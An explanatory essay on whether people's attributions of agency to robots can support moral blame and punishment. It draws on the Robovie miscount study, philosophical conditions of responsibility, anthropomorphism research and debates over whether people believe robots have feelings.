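# Attributing agency to robots: whether it can support moral judgement, blame and punishment

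## What it means to treat a robot as an agent

People attribute agency to a robot when they take it to plan, choose and act for itself, whether or not it does. They often say, for example, that a robot vacuum wants to get under the sofa or that a chess program is setting a trap. Some also blame the machine when harm follows. Psychologists study how such attributions arise and how far people act on them. Philosophers dispute whether these attributions can ever support moral judgement, blame or punishment, or whether people who make them are mistaking a mechanism for a mind.

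In a laboratory game at the University of Washington, a student has two minutes to find seven objects in a room and win $20, while a humanlike robot called Robovie keeps count. The student finds more than seven, but Robovie announces five, says sorry, and withholds the prize. When the student objects, the robot answers that it never makes mistakes like that. One player told it, "You're lying. I said each one of them."

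*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) contains the whole script, including the robot's reply to players who ask to see the human experimenter: "I am the one responsible." The robot decided nothing, because a researcher hidden in another room controlled it (University of Washington, *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield*, 2012). The players did not know this when they argued with the robot, and in interviews afterwards 65 percent of the 40 players held it accountable to some degree.

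### Four claims in one accusation

The player who calls the robot a liar may be claiming any or all of four things: that the robot caused the loss, that it acted, that it is at fault, and that it should be punished.

The claim about cause is true, since the player would have won if the robot had announced eleven. But a vending machine that keeps a customer's change also causes a loss, and causing a loss does not by itself make something morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it.

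On the usual philosophical account, behaviour counts as an action only if a mental state such as a desire, an intention or a decision causes it. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) sets out this account before criticising it. On this account, a cat can act, unlike a plant. A speed bump slows drivers down, but the person who intended that works for the road authority. Robovie in the laboratory game was more like the speed bump than the cat, because the intention to deny the prize belonged to the people who wrote the script.

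Something might act without being at fault. One player compared the robot to "a little baby" that breaks something without knowing what it is doing, and said that you can't get mad at it. Another blamed the robot, saying "he chose to fail me," and added that nobody had told it to do so, although somebody had.

Whether anyone should compensate the player or be punished is also a separate question from who was at fault. The laboratory could give the player the $20 because the player had earned it, regardless of who was to blame for the miscount, and a player could think the robot guilty without wanting anything done about it.

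Ordinary words make these claims hard to tell apart, "responsible" most of all. When the robot says it is the one responsible, the sentence can mean that counting is its job, that its count settled the outcome, or that it is to blame. The interviewers tried to avoid this ambiguity by asking for separate ratings, from 1 to 7, of how responsible and how accountable the robot was.

### Minds, agents and patients

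Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human properties, especially mental capacities, to something that is not human. Some writers use the word only for mistaken attributions, but under this definition the attribution can be true. A person who says that a dog is frightened of thunder, for example, attributes a mental state to a non-human and is very probably right. The most closely related idea is the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting and explaining what a thing does by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that someone may credit a car or a clock with "a mind of its own" and still accept that real mental states might require something like a brain. We therefore cannot tell from the words alone what the speaker believes.

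When people see a mind in something, they may perceive agency, experience or both. Perceived agency is the impression that a thing plans, chooses and acts for itself, and perceived experience is the impression that it feels, such as pain or joy. In a 2007 study, people judged the mental qualities of a range of beings and often rated the two differently. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents saw God as an agent capable of moral action but with little capacity for experience. They gave a fetus little agency and a middling amount of experience, rated normal adults high on both, and gave a dead person neither. People who played with Robovie also tended to see more agency than experience in the robot, though the pattern was weaker than for God. About three quarters thought that it could think, but only about 30 percent thought that it had emotions,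 as the journalist Ackerman reported in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. Half thought it was conscious, a quality that does not fit neatly under either agency or experience.

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold responsible for doing so. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. For example, an adult who shakes a toddler wrongs the toddler, but a toddler who pulls a vase off a table wrongs nobody. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, say that people often perceive moral agency and patiency as matters of degree, with the adult higher in agency and the child, who is more vulnerable, higher in patiency. A dog is an agent because it acts on what it wants, and a moral patient because cruelty wrongs it, but on the usual view it is not a moral agent.

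That last verdict depends on how one uses the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a proposal by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders to call anything a moral agent if it is the source of a morally charged action. They therefore include the search-and-rescue dog. They think such a dog is accountable, in that people may correct or punish it, but not responsible. Their usage makes it easy to call a robot a moral agent because the term no longer implies responsibility, which is what the angry player was asserting.

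A company is a harder case than a dog. It makes decisions, signs contracts and pays fines, and people readily blame it, though few suppose that it feels anything. This suggests that people can blame an agent without believing it has feelings. But a company is an imperfect model for a robot, because the people in it can understand the complaint, feel ashamed and change the policy. Kneer, a philosopher at the University of Zürich, and a co-author included groups in an experiment in which 513 participants read about a human, a group or an AI system that knowingly risked substantial harm.

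### Blame, blameworthiness and sanction

To blame someone is to hold them at fault for a wrong, in judgement, feeling or speech. Someone is blameworthy if it would be fitting to blame them, whether or not anyone does. A thief whom nobody suspects is therefore blameworthy but not blamed. If the owner of the stolen goods suspects the cleaner, the owner is blaming someone who is not blameworthy. A driver who swears at a speed bump acts as if blaming it, but presumably does not think it is at fault.

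A sanction is a burden that someone imposes in response to a wrong, from a rebuke to legal punishment. Philosophers often take blameworthiness to involve liability to sanction, which is one reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have written much more about blame than about praise. Compensation and repair are responses to harm that can look like sanctions. Compensation makes up for a loss, and a company may owe it even for a leak that no care could have prevented. Repair stops the loss from happening again, as when an engineer fixes a counting program that miscounts. With robots, repair and sanction are easy to confuse. One player was ready to forgive Robovie if whatever was wrong with it "could be altered to be corrected." Kahn and colleagues left that answer unclassified because they could not tell whether the player wanted the robot to make amends or wanted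 someone to fix it.

### The standard conditions of moral responsibility

On most accounts, someone is a fitting target of blame only if they acted with enough freedom and were suitably aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Both go back to Aristotle. Other accounts also require a causal link between the agent and the outcome, which Robovie's player can assume.

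Philosophers disagree about what control is. Some say that a person acts freely only if they could have done otherwise. On this view, if the past and the laws of nature fix every event, nobody acts freely, and human beings are no more responsible than robots. Compatibilists, who think that responsibility can coexist with determinism, require less. Harry Frankfurt gave their best-known example in 1969. Jones is considering an action, and Black will interfere with his thinking if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones goes ahead, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics reply that the story either assumes determinism, which is the point at issue, or leaves Jones some alternative.

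People often say that robots only do what their programming makes them do. If compatibilists are right, this alone does not excuse a robot, because human choices have causes too. Stronger objections to holding a robot responsible are that it makes no choices at all, or that someone else installed whatever it has in place of reasons. The second objection also applies to brainwashed people, who may act just as they choose while observers still doubt that they are responsible. When engineers call a robot autonomous, they mean that it can carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without a human operator. A robot can do this without having control in the philosophers' sense. Robovie had a hidden operator, so it was not autonomous even in the engineers' sense.

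The knowledge condition covers several kinds of awareness. Suppose that John presses a button on the wall of a gym, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. His blameworthiness seems to depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing (he may have mistaken the button for a light switch), what made it wrong, its possible consequences, and the option of not pressing the button. Philosophers disagree about each of these. For example, some require John to believe that the act is wrong, while others think it is enough that he knows it will hurt Mary.

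Accusing a robot of lying makes a strong claim about its agency. A speaker who gives a wrong total is lying only if they believe it is wrong; otherwise they have made a mistake. Kahn and colleagues used this distinction to classify the players' protests. They counted "I got eleven" as an objection and "You're lying!" as an accusation, meaning a claim that the robot was misleading the player on purpose.

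Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. If John threw away the booklet that explained the button, most philosophers would trace his blame for the fall to that earlier carelessness. When a machine miscounts, tracing blame in the same way leads to the people who built, tested or deployed it, because the machine never had information that it could carelessly discard.

Consciousness is the disputed part. Coeckelbergh, following the philosopher Kenneth Himma, lists it as a precondition of the other two because free choice presupposes conscious deliberation and punishment presupposes a being that can be put in an unpleasant mental state. Carissa Véliz similarly argues that computers may act like moral agents but lack sentience, and so are "moral zombies." Dennett instead suggested that one could hold a computer responsible if it could reflect on its own mental states, as the fictional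 HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The two sides later argued about whether anything could do that without being conscious.

Many people would blame a babysitter who forgets that an infant has an allergy and feeds it the wrong food, even though she was not thinking of the allergy at the time. Several philosophers conclude from such cases that responsibility does not require conscious awareness of what matters. But this gives no reason to think that a robot with no inner life could be at fault, because the babysitter is a conscious being who was not thinking of one fact.

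Nobody can directly observe consciousness in another person or in a machine. Coeckelbergh therefore argues for going by appearances, and calls the responsibility attributed on that basis virtual responsibility. Even he thinks it would justify only virtual blame, if any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2023 revision, reported broad agreement that computers at the time were not moral agents in the sense that they could be held morally responsible.

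### What it means for an attribution to be sustained

Someone who asks whether attributions of agency to robots can be sustained may mean whether the attributions last for weeks or months, whether they persist after people learn how the robot works, or whether they are justified. An attribution can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A belief that a robot is an agent can last for years without good grounds, and still not survive an explanation of the robot's behaviour. For example, an owner might believe for two years that her robot vacuum avoids one room out of spite, when her only evidence is that it never goes in. She then reads in the manual that its sensors register very dark carpet as the edge of a stair, and she immediately drops the belief.

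The feeling that a robot acted as an agent can persist after someone learns the facts, even when nothing justifies it. Imagine a player who learns that a hidden operator controlled Robovie, fully accepts this, and still feels on the way home that the robot cheated. The feeling is gone by the next morning, and it was unjustified while it lasted because the robot had decided nothing.

Justification can be just as brief. During their fifteen minutes with Robovie, players had decent grounds for believing that it kept the score itself. It moved around, looked at what they pointed to and answered when they spoke, and the researchers had carefully hidden the operator. The interviewer told players about the operator at the end of the interview, so a reasonable player would have given up the belief within about an hour of forming it.

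The players' belief was also false. Good evidence can justify a false belief, and an accuser who relies on it may be reasonable, but it does not put the accused at fault. Blaming the robot in the fuller sense would be justified only if the robot met the conditions of responsibility, whatever the players had reason to think.

For the same reason, the number of people who regard a robot as an agent cannot settle whether it is one. Kneer notes that philosophers find it patently absurd to blame robots, while participants in recent experiments do blame them. The philosophers could still be right, because a common judgement can be wrong. One of Robovie's players told it, "I think you rigged the test." The researchers had rigged it, so the accusation against the robot was false, and it would have been false even if all forty players had made it.

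An attribution of agency can also be true even if few people make it. Suppose that a warehouse controller in a grey cabinet, with no face or voice, really did form plans and weigh them against one another. Hardly anyone would credit it with agency. The few who did would be right, though perhaps for bad reasons. The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes a poisoner, Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for passing off sugar as arsenic. This time the powder is real, so Dorfman's belief that he has arsenic is true, but he had no good reason to hold it. Similarly, someone who thinks every household appliance forms plans would be right about the controller by luck.

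## Why people see agency in machines

Movement alone can lead people to see a thing as an agent, even if it has no face or voice. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's outline opens and closes like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard cutouts on a glass plate, shifting them slightly between shots.

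### What viewers saw in three moving shapes

In Heider and Simmel's animated film, a large triangle goes into a rectangle and shuts the door. A small triangle and a disc appear, and the large triangle comes out and strikes the small one repeatedly while the disc slips inside. The large triangle goes in after the disc and approaches it in one corner after another, until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The pair shut the large triangle in and circle each other outside. When the large triangle comes out, it follows them twice around the rectangle. They then leave the screen, and it hits the rectangle's walls until the walls break. This is hard to describe without words like "slips" and "strikes". Heider and Simmel kept a few such words in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too difficult to understand.

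They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Only one used almost entirely geometric terms, and she too called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen women told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, the girl hides, and the first man wrecks his own room in a rage.

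The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Asked what kind of person the big triangle was, 35 of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. These answers show how closely viewers agree about a character once they are looking for one, but only the first group's answers are evidence that viewers see shapes as people unprompted.

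Heider and Simmel traced much of this agreement to where a movement seems to start. If the large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and the small one then moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When a triangle and the door move together, the movement doesn't show which is pushing the other, but every viewer saw the triangle move the door, probably because the triangles move by themselves elsewhere in the film and the door never does. Viewers inferred motives from the surrounding events. The disc's movement into the rectangle doesn't show why it enters, but 33 of the 36 women in the second group said that it went in for protection or to get away from the fight. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, again with instructions to see the shapes as people, their stories varied far more. Some said the small triangle and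 the disc chased the large triangle around the house, and others said the large triangle led them.

The psychologists concluded that viewers interpret movements as the acts of people with motives, and that this is useful because it connects passing changes to something that lasts, such as a person's character. They did not claim to know which mental processes produce this interpretation: "These questions cannot be answered on the basis of these experiments." They also did not ask whether anyone believed that a triangle could be angry.

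Later writers sometimes make the result sound more surprising than it was. *When robots appear to have a mind*, by van der Woerdt and Haselager, describes the shapes as moving randomly. But Heider and Simmel planned the movements, and their own list of scenes includes a fight that the large triangle wins, so viewers saw a quarrel because the film contained one. The experiment shows how little it takes to convey a quarrel, which is a weaker claim than saying that people see quarrels everywhere.

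### Knowledge, prediction and company

People differ in whether they see an agent in a machine, and the same person may see one only on some days. The film does not explain this variation, but in 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of it. They named three causes: knowledge about human beings, which comes to mind when people look at other things (elicited agent knowledge); the wish to understand and predict (effectance motivation); and the wish for company (sociality motivation).

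Suppose a woman watches her robot vacuum roll up to a bedroom door, stop, turn around and drive back to its charger. The theory predicts that her first thought will be that it changed its mind, because she knows far more about people than about vacuum cleaners and that is how she would explain a person doing the same thing. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, an article on Epley's research, describes this reaction as automatic and says that features such as eyes or a voice can trigger it. A vacuum that announces "I'm going home" would therefore prompt this interpretation more strongly.

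The owner may then correct this reading. If she knows that the machine returns to its charger when the battery runs low, she can replace "it changed its mind" with "the battery is low." She won't if she has never heard of this feature, or if she is on the phone and not thinking about it. Young children should correct less often because they know less about how machines work. So the theory implies only that people tend to start with the human reading, not that everyone ends up seeing a mind in the vacuum.

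The wish to predict matters most when the machine is erratic. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by one of the theory's three authors, takes the idea of effectance from the psychologist White, who used the term in 1959 for the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings through control, prediction and understanding. If the vacuum turned back at the same spot every day, its owner would soon stop wondering why. But suppose it skips the bedroom on Tuesday, cleans it on Wednesday and stops halfway on Thursday. If she decides that "it doesn't like the bedroom when the window is open", she can at least try closing the window. She has more reason to look for an explanation if she needs the floor clean before guests arrive.

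An owner who lives alone may also want company. She might name the vacuum, greet it, and take its return to the hall as a sign that it came to find her. People are more likely to attribute social qualities to non-human things when they lack social connection, according to *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, an article that applies all three factors to humanlike characters on a screen. This motive probably explains less about blame, because wanting a companion gives someone a reason to see affection in a machine but no obvious reason to see guilt. Someone who wants to know why the bedroom is still dirty may well look for a decision the machine made.

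The theory also predicts that some people will hardly anthropomorphise the vacuum at all. An engineer who designed it, lives with a large family and watches it do what it always does has another explanation for its behaviour and neither of the two motives.

### Inference from particular cues

The psychologist Bertram Malle argues that people infer particular mental capacities from particular cues, rather than automatically responding to a robot with a general idea of a human being. They may therefore grant a robot one capacity while denying it another. The owner of the vacuum might well say that it noticed a chair, since it drove around the chair, without supposing that it felt embarrassed when it got stuck.

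Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, describe evidence that people credited robots with feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong based on facial features alone. People relied more on arms, legs and hands when judging whether a robot could deal with the physical world. Phillips and de Visser suggest that hospitals might therefore want robots without the facial features that make people see a moral decision-maker. Malle and his colleagues also found that a robot's appearance affects blame. Van der Woerdt and Haselager report that people in that study, who judged drawings of agents facing a moral dilemma, blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human and a mechanical-looking robot much less.

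A cue alone rarely determines what people attribute to a robot. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot with humanlike eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. A third, who designs robots, may attribute nothing human to it but expect others to.

Viewers' responses to the door in Heider and Simmel's film favour Malle's account. They brought the same knowledge of human beings to the door as to the triangles, but none of them said that the door had pushed anyone, because it never moved on its own. Still, the two accounts are compatible up to a point. Epley and his colleagues allow for correction, and Phillips and de Visser describe anthropomorphism as a default process while insisting that different features prompt different attributions. Researchers could test the accounts against each other by distracting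 people as they watch a robot. If people first see the robot as fully human and then correct that view, distraction should make them attribute more human qualities of every kind to it, including feelings. If they work from cues, distraction might make them careless, but it should not make the robot seem more human in every respect.

Chatbots can give humanlike cues without having a body. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, list first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", names, voices and avatars. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that humanlike cues in text-based chatbots had only a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust and rapport. This counts against the idea that a few humanlike cues set off a complete social response. But chatbots without these extra cues already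 answer in fluent sentences, so adding a name or an emoji may not make much difference.

### Perceived minds across robots, chatbots and cars

The distinction between perceived agency and perceived experience comes from a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They showed participants pictures and short descriptions of 13 beings, including God, a fetus, a dead person and a social robot, and asked about mental capacities such as the capacity to feel fear. The ratings varied along those two dimensions. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), the robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about the same as a dead person on experience. Other researchers have since proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, though a later study of robots found the same two.

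Ladak and colleagues then ran a much wider comparison of 26 entities. Fourteen were AI systems, and the rest ranged from a rock to an adult human. The 975 participants, chosen to match the United States population by age, sex and ethnicity, each rated about half of the entities. For each entity, they saw a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered two questions about each of four qualities on a scale from 0 to 100.

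| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (21.9) | Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy (39.4) | Rock (4.0) | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) | Plate (3.6) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) | Plate (9.3) | 94.3 |
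| Moral patiency | Roomba (18.4) | Jennie (35.9) | Rock (11.7) | 95.4 |

Participants rated every AI system below an ant for agency. Having a body made less difference than one might expect. Of the AI systems, Cicero, which has no body, was rated highest for agency, while Jennie, a robot puppy, was rated lowest for agency and highest for experience. ChatGPT's rating for experience was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. These results roughly fit Malle's account, since strategy suggests planning and a puppy's face suggests feeling. However, participants had already read that Cicero can "use deceptive strategies" and that Jennie provides emotional support, so the ratings partly reflect those descriptions. The ratings may also understate the impression a system makes in use. Ladak and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher for both agency and experience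 after reading its answers to just three prompts.

The figures for moral agency are higher and harder to interpret. The self-driving car scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat, though all the AI systems scored well below a corporation. Perceived planning alone cannot explain the car's lead, because Cicero scored highest for agency but relatively low for moral agency. Across the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as well as perceived agency did. The danger a car poses may also have raised its score. Participants answered two questions, one about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and the other about how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Someone horrified at the thought of a car running over a pedestrian could give a high rating on the question about harm without blaming the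 car.

How people see a machine may also depend on how others describe it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They also held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, some in 2021 and some in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. One of the three main debates they identified is about mind, and views range from AI as a passive tool to AI as a humanlike coworker or companion. They found that the professionals used such general pictures of AI to deal with practical difficulties, including the question of who is responsible for its effects on society.

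Learning more about machines may not always correct the impression that they have agency. In the case of the vacuum, knowledge about machines competes with knowledge about people, and learning about the battery removes the impression of a decision. But much of what newspaper readers now learn about AI describes it as a colleague or a companion, and learning more of that kind would not correct the impression. Anthis and colleagues show that these descriptions are in circulation, but their material ends in mid-2024 and cannot show how many people accept them.

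### Robots that seem not to try

A machine's behaviour can also affect whether people think it is at fault. Van der Woerdt and Haselager started from the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge one another. If a student fails a test after working hard, others tend to feel sorry for the student and may offer to help. If the student fails after going out partying, they are more likely to be annoyed and refuse to help. According to Weiner, people react differently because they think a person can control effort but not ability.

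To find out whether the same holds for robots, van der Woerdt and Haselager made videos of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot has to put a toy giraffe in a box. Thirty-one participants saw versions that suggested a lack of ability where, for example, the giraffe falls from the robot's hands on the way. Another 32 saw versions meant to suggest a lack of effort where, for example, the robot grasps the giraffe properly and then throws it away. After each video, participants rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5.

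Those who saw the apparent lack of effort attributed more agency to the robot (an average of 2.80 against 2.12), blamed it more (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in it (1.53 against 1.18). People who attributed more agency to the robot tended to blame it more, and once the researchers controlled for attributed agency, the groups no longer differed in blame. This fits Weiner's idea that people first see control and then assign responsibility. But participants gave all these ratings at the same point, so the order could be the reverse.

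Even the higher figure for blame is near the bottom of the scale. The groups did not differ detectably in anger, pity or sympathy, or in their willingness to help the robot, let it try again, put it away or sell it. Van der Woerdt and Haselager contrast this with the stronger reactions that Weiner found towards people, but they did not show anyone a video of a human failing at the same tasks. They tested ten reactions separately, and the difference in blame (p = 0.019) would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, though the difference in disappointment (p = 0.003) would.

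Participants did not always separate agency from experience. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.85, so people who thought the robot controlled its behaviour usually also credited it with more beliefs, desires and emotions. Many participants attributed nothing at all to the robot. About 44 percent of the answers in the group that saw a lack of ability were "not at all", compared with 26 percent in the other group.

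The researchers' main doubt is that surprise could explain their results. The robot that threw the giraffe was less predictable than the one that dropped it, and when they controlled for predictability, the difference in agency shrank and the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. Participants may therefore have looked for a decision because the robot did something odd, as Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would expect, rather than because it seemed lazy. It is unclear whether the robot seemed lazy at all, since picking up a toy, carrying it towards the box and then flinging it aside looks more like defiance than a lack of effort.

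## Belief, make-believe or manner of speaking

The people who watched a robot throw away a toy giraffe could credit it with desires by choosing a number from 1 to 5, but the number does not show what they meant by a desire. Suppose a visitor to a science museum plays noughts and crosses against a robot. The robot blocks two of her lines, completes one of its own and raises its arms, and she says, "The robot wanted to win." She may literally believe this, or believe it without being aware that she does. She may be playing along, as people do with a puppet. Or she may have found that describing the robot as wanting things is the quickest way to predict its next move.

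### Four states behind one sentence

If the visitor literally believes what she said, she will stand by it when asked whether she really means it. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, did this when he insisted that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. His case is relevant because he knew he was dealing with a machine. When Google's Duplex system telephoned a restaurant to book a table, the staff took it for a human caller. They presumably thought the caller wanted a table, but that doesn't show what people believe about machines, because they didn't know they were talking to one.

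Kate Darling, who has written widely on how people relate to robots, wrote in 2021 that most people do not believe "intellectually" that a robot has an inner life, but may believe it "on a more intuitive and subconscious level". In the same way, a man may be curt with his mother-in-law because he believes she resents him, yet sincerely deny believing it. An owner may likewise feel guilty about putting a robot back in its box because of a belief she would deny. Sparrow (2002) made a harsher version of the claim in *The march of the robot dogs*, arguing that lonely older people can benefit much from a robot pet only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal, and that this self-deception breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately.

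Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, rejects the charge of sentimentality by comparing robot pets with characters in novels. Readers feel real sorrow for Anna Karenina without trying to console her, and nobody accuses them of thinking she exists. On this view, an owner who is delighted when a robot dog greets him entertains the thought that the dog is happy to see him, without believing it. The museum visitor would be doing the same if she groaned at the robot's victory and then asked the attendant which company made it.

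Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other strategies for prediction. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, explain the three with cars. A person takes the physical stance when describing how petrol burns in the cylinders, and the design stance when saying that pressing the pedal opens a valve and makes the car speed up. A person who sees a self-driving car signal and says that it "wants" to change lanes is taking the intentional stance, which is somewhat less accurate but takes much less effort.

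The intentional stance is justified when it predicts behaviour reliably. A cyclist who brakes because the car "wants" to move over is justified in thinking this way if cars that signal usually do move over. The stance fails when a robot cannot do what a person with the same goal would do. For example, the museum visitor might expect a robot that wants to win to try harder after losing a game, but find that it plays exactly as before. Someone who jokes that "this dishwasher hates me" is doing something different, because they are not predicting anything. Dennett went further than most people who use his term. He thought that anything whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, so he would not have called the cyclist's remark a mere figure of speech.

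### The case against a common belief in feelings

In 2024 the philosopher Simon Coghlan questioned the widespread claim that people commonly believe, if only subconsciously, that some machines really have feelings. He accepts that people behave in ways that prompt the claim. People have refused to "torture" a robot that yowls when someone holds it upside down, and a colonel condemned as inhumane a test that blew the legs off a mine-detecting robot. But people could do all this without believing that the machines have feelings, and many of them would deny believing it. Coghlan says only that the claim's defenders have not justified it, not that he has refuted it.

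He starts with a very simple case, Heider and Simmel's triangles, which people described as angry. Defenders of the claim often say that the same mental process is at work whether an object is vaguely or vividly humanlike: people infer feelings from a resemblance, or project their own feelings onto the object. If that process produces belief, then those people believed that triangles can be angry, which hardly anyone accepts. So either the process does not always produce belief, or the process is different for robots. Defenders can take the second option and limit their claim to more humanlike machines, but then they can no longer use the triangles as evidence.

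Darling argues that the impulse behind people's relationships with animals also drives their relationships with robots. Coghlan doubts that people usually project human feelings onto animals. He borrows an example from Sparrow, who points out that dogs are some of our clearest examples of loyalty. We did not first learn what loyalty is from people and then extend the idea to dogs. Coghlan thinks the same is true of pain, fear and joy, which people came to understand by living with both humans and animals. People may sometimes project feelings, as when an owner decides that a dog caught eating a birthday cake feels terribly guilty.

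This argument is less damaging than the one about triangles. It concerns where our concept of fear comes from, and people can misapply a concept whatever its origin. Someone who learned what fear is from dogs as well as from people could still be wrong to see it in a robot dog. Coghlan allows that defenders could drop the comparison with animals and keep the rest of their view.

Coghlan himself compares robots with puppets and film characters. In the film *Sleepless in Seattle*, a woman bursts into tears while describing what happens to Terry, the heroine of an older film. The men with her are unmoved, and she starts to laugh at herself. She is no longer absorbed in the story, but she never believed that Terry was really hurt, and the men do not suppose that she did. Coghlan thinks that a person who pities a robot may likewise be absorbed in how it looks and sounds. He thinks this takes no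 effort of imagination when the robot is crying and writhing, whereas a child has to make an effort to imagine that a blank-faced doll is upset. It is then natural to say "the robot is sad", as one would of a sulking puppet, without meaning that it feels anything.

Coghlan also suggests that many people may regard the idea of a machine with feelings as sheer nonsense, like that of a sad rock. He offers no evidence for this, and the interviews with Robovie's players count against it, since many of them credited the robot with consciousness or emotions. He would answer that such reports need interpreting, because a person may say that a machine has feelings without meaning feelings like ours. This is fair, but he also sets aside behaviour and brain scans as inconclusive. If speech, behaviour and bodily reactions all fail to show what someone believes about a robot, it is hard to see what could.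 He leaves his opponents to find a response to robots that differs in kind from our responses to fiction.

### Puppets, and robots that answer back

A robot differs from Anna Karenina in ways that might matter. People can hug it, insult it, apologise to it and get an answer, and their dealings with it can develop over months. Coghlan replies that this contrast is exaggerated, since readers followed Harry Potter for years and puppets can respond unpredictably to an audience. He adds that a puppet has a body and a character in a novel does not, yet people do not believe that either has feelings, so having a body does not by itself produce the belief.

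The reply works better for bodies than for conversation. When a puppet answers a heckler, a real mind is answering, and the audience knows it is the puppeteer's. With a robot, the audience may not know where the answer comes from. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, defend a theory close to Coghlan's but acknowledge this difference. They note that a robot's controls are out of sight and that some people suspect, often rightly, that someone nearby is operating it.

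On Clark and Fischer's theory, people can think about a robot in three ways, just as they can see Michelangelo's *David* as a block of marble, a statue, or a young man about to fight Goliath. They can think of the humanoid robot Asimo as a machine made of metal and plastic, a prop that represents a character, or the character itself. When Ben plays football with Asimo, the ball and the kick are real, but he pretends that the fictional character has kicked him the ball, while remaining aware of the machine.

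Clark and Fischer's best evidence is how quickly people change from one way of thinking to another. When a robot called Smooth said "Cheers!" to three Danish adults, one raised her glass and answered in English. She then turned to a friend and spoke to him in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a person who spoke only English. Her two friends never answered the robot. In another study, people had to direct Aibo, a robot dog, along a route. When it asked how they were, some asked the same in return, but one waited two seconds and said, "Go straight." Such differences count against the idea that people respond socially to machines automatically. In an online forum for Aibo owners, people described their robots as sad or angry and called them family, but 75 percent of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

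Children's answers about Robovie are weaker evidence. In a study of 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15, 60 percent said Robovie had feelings and 89 percent said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer say this is because the name "Robovie" can refer either to the character, who has feelings, or to the machine, which has a price. But dogs have feelings, and people buy and sell them. A child who literally believed Robovie was something like a dog would have answered yes to both questions.

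Several critics objected that people treat robots as real social agents and have real emotions towards them. Clark and Fischer (2023) reply in *On depicting social agents* that their theory predicts this, since filmgoers cry real tears over invented deaths. They also describe illusions that feel true to people who know they are false. For example, Asimo's voice comes from its chest, but people hear it coming from where its mouth would be. This suggests another explanation for the owner's guilt about the box. Like the illusion about the voice, her guilt may persist even though she does not believe, at any level, that the robot minds.

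### Whether people believe that a robot knows what it is doing

Coghlan's arguments are about feelings. He explicitly sets aside the belief that a machine has a kind of autonomy, agency or intelligence that doesn't involve experience. This belief matters more for the museum visitor, and it is not obviously false, since a program that plays noughts and crosses does select moves that lead to a win. People could rightly reject a robot's sadness as make-believe and still sincerely think that the robot knew something, decided something or took a risk.

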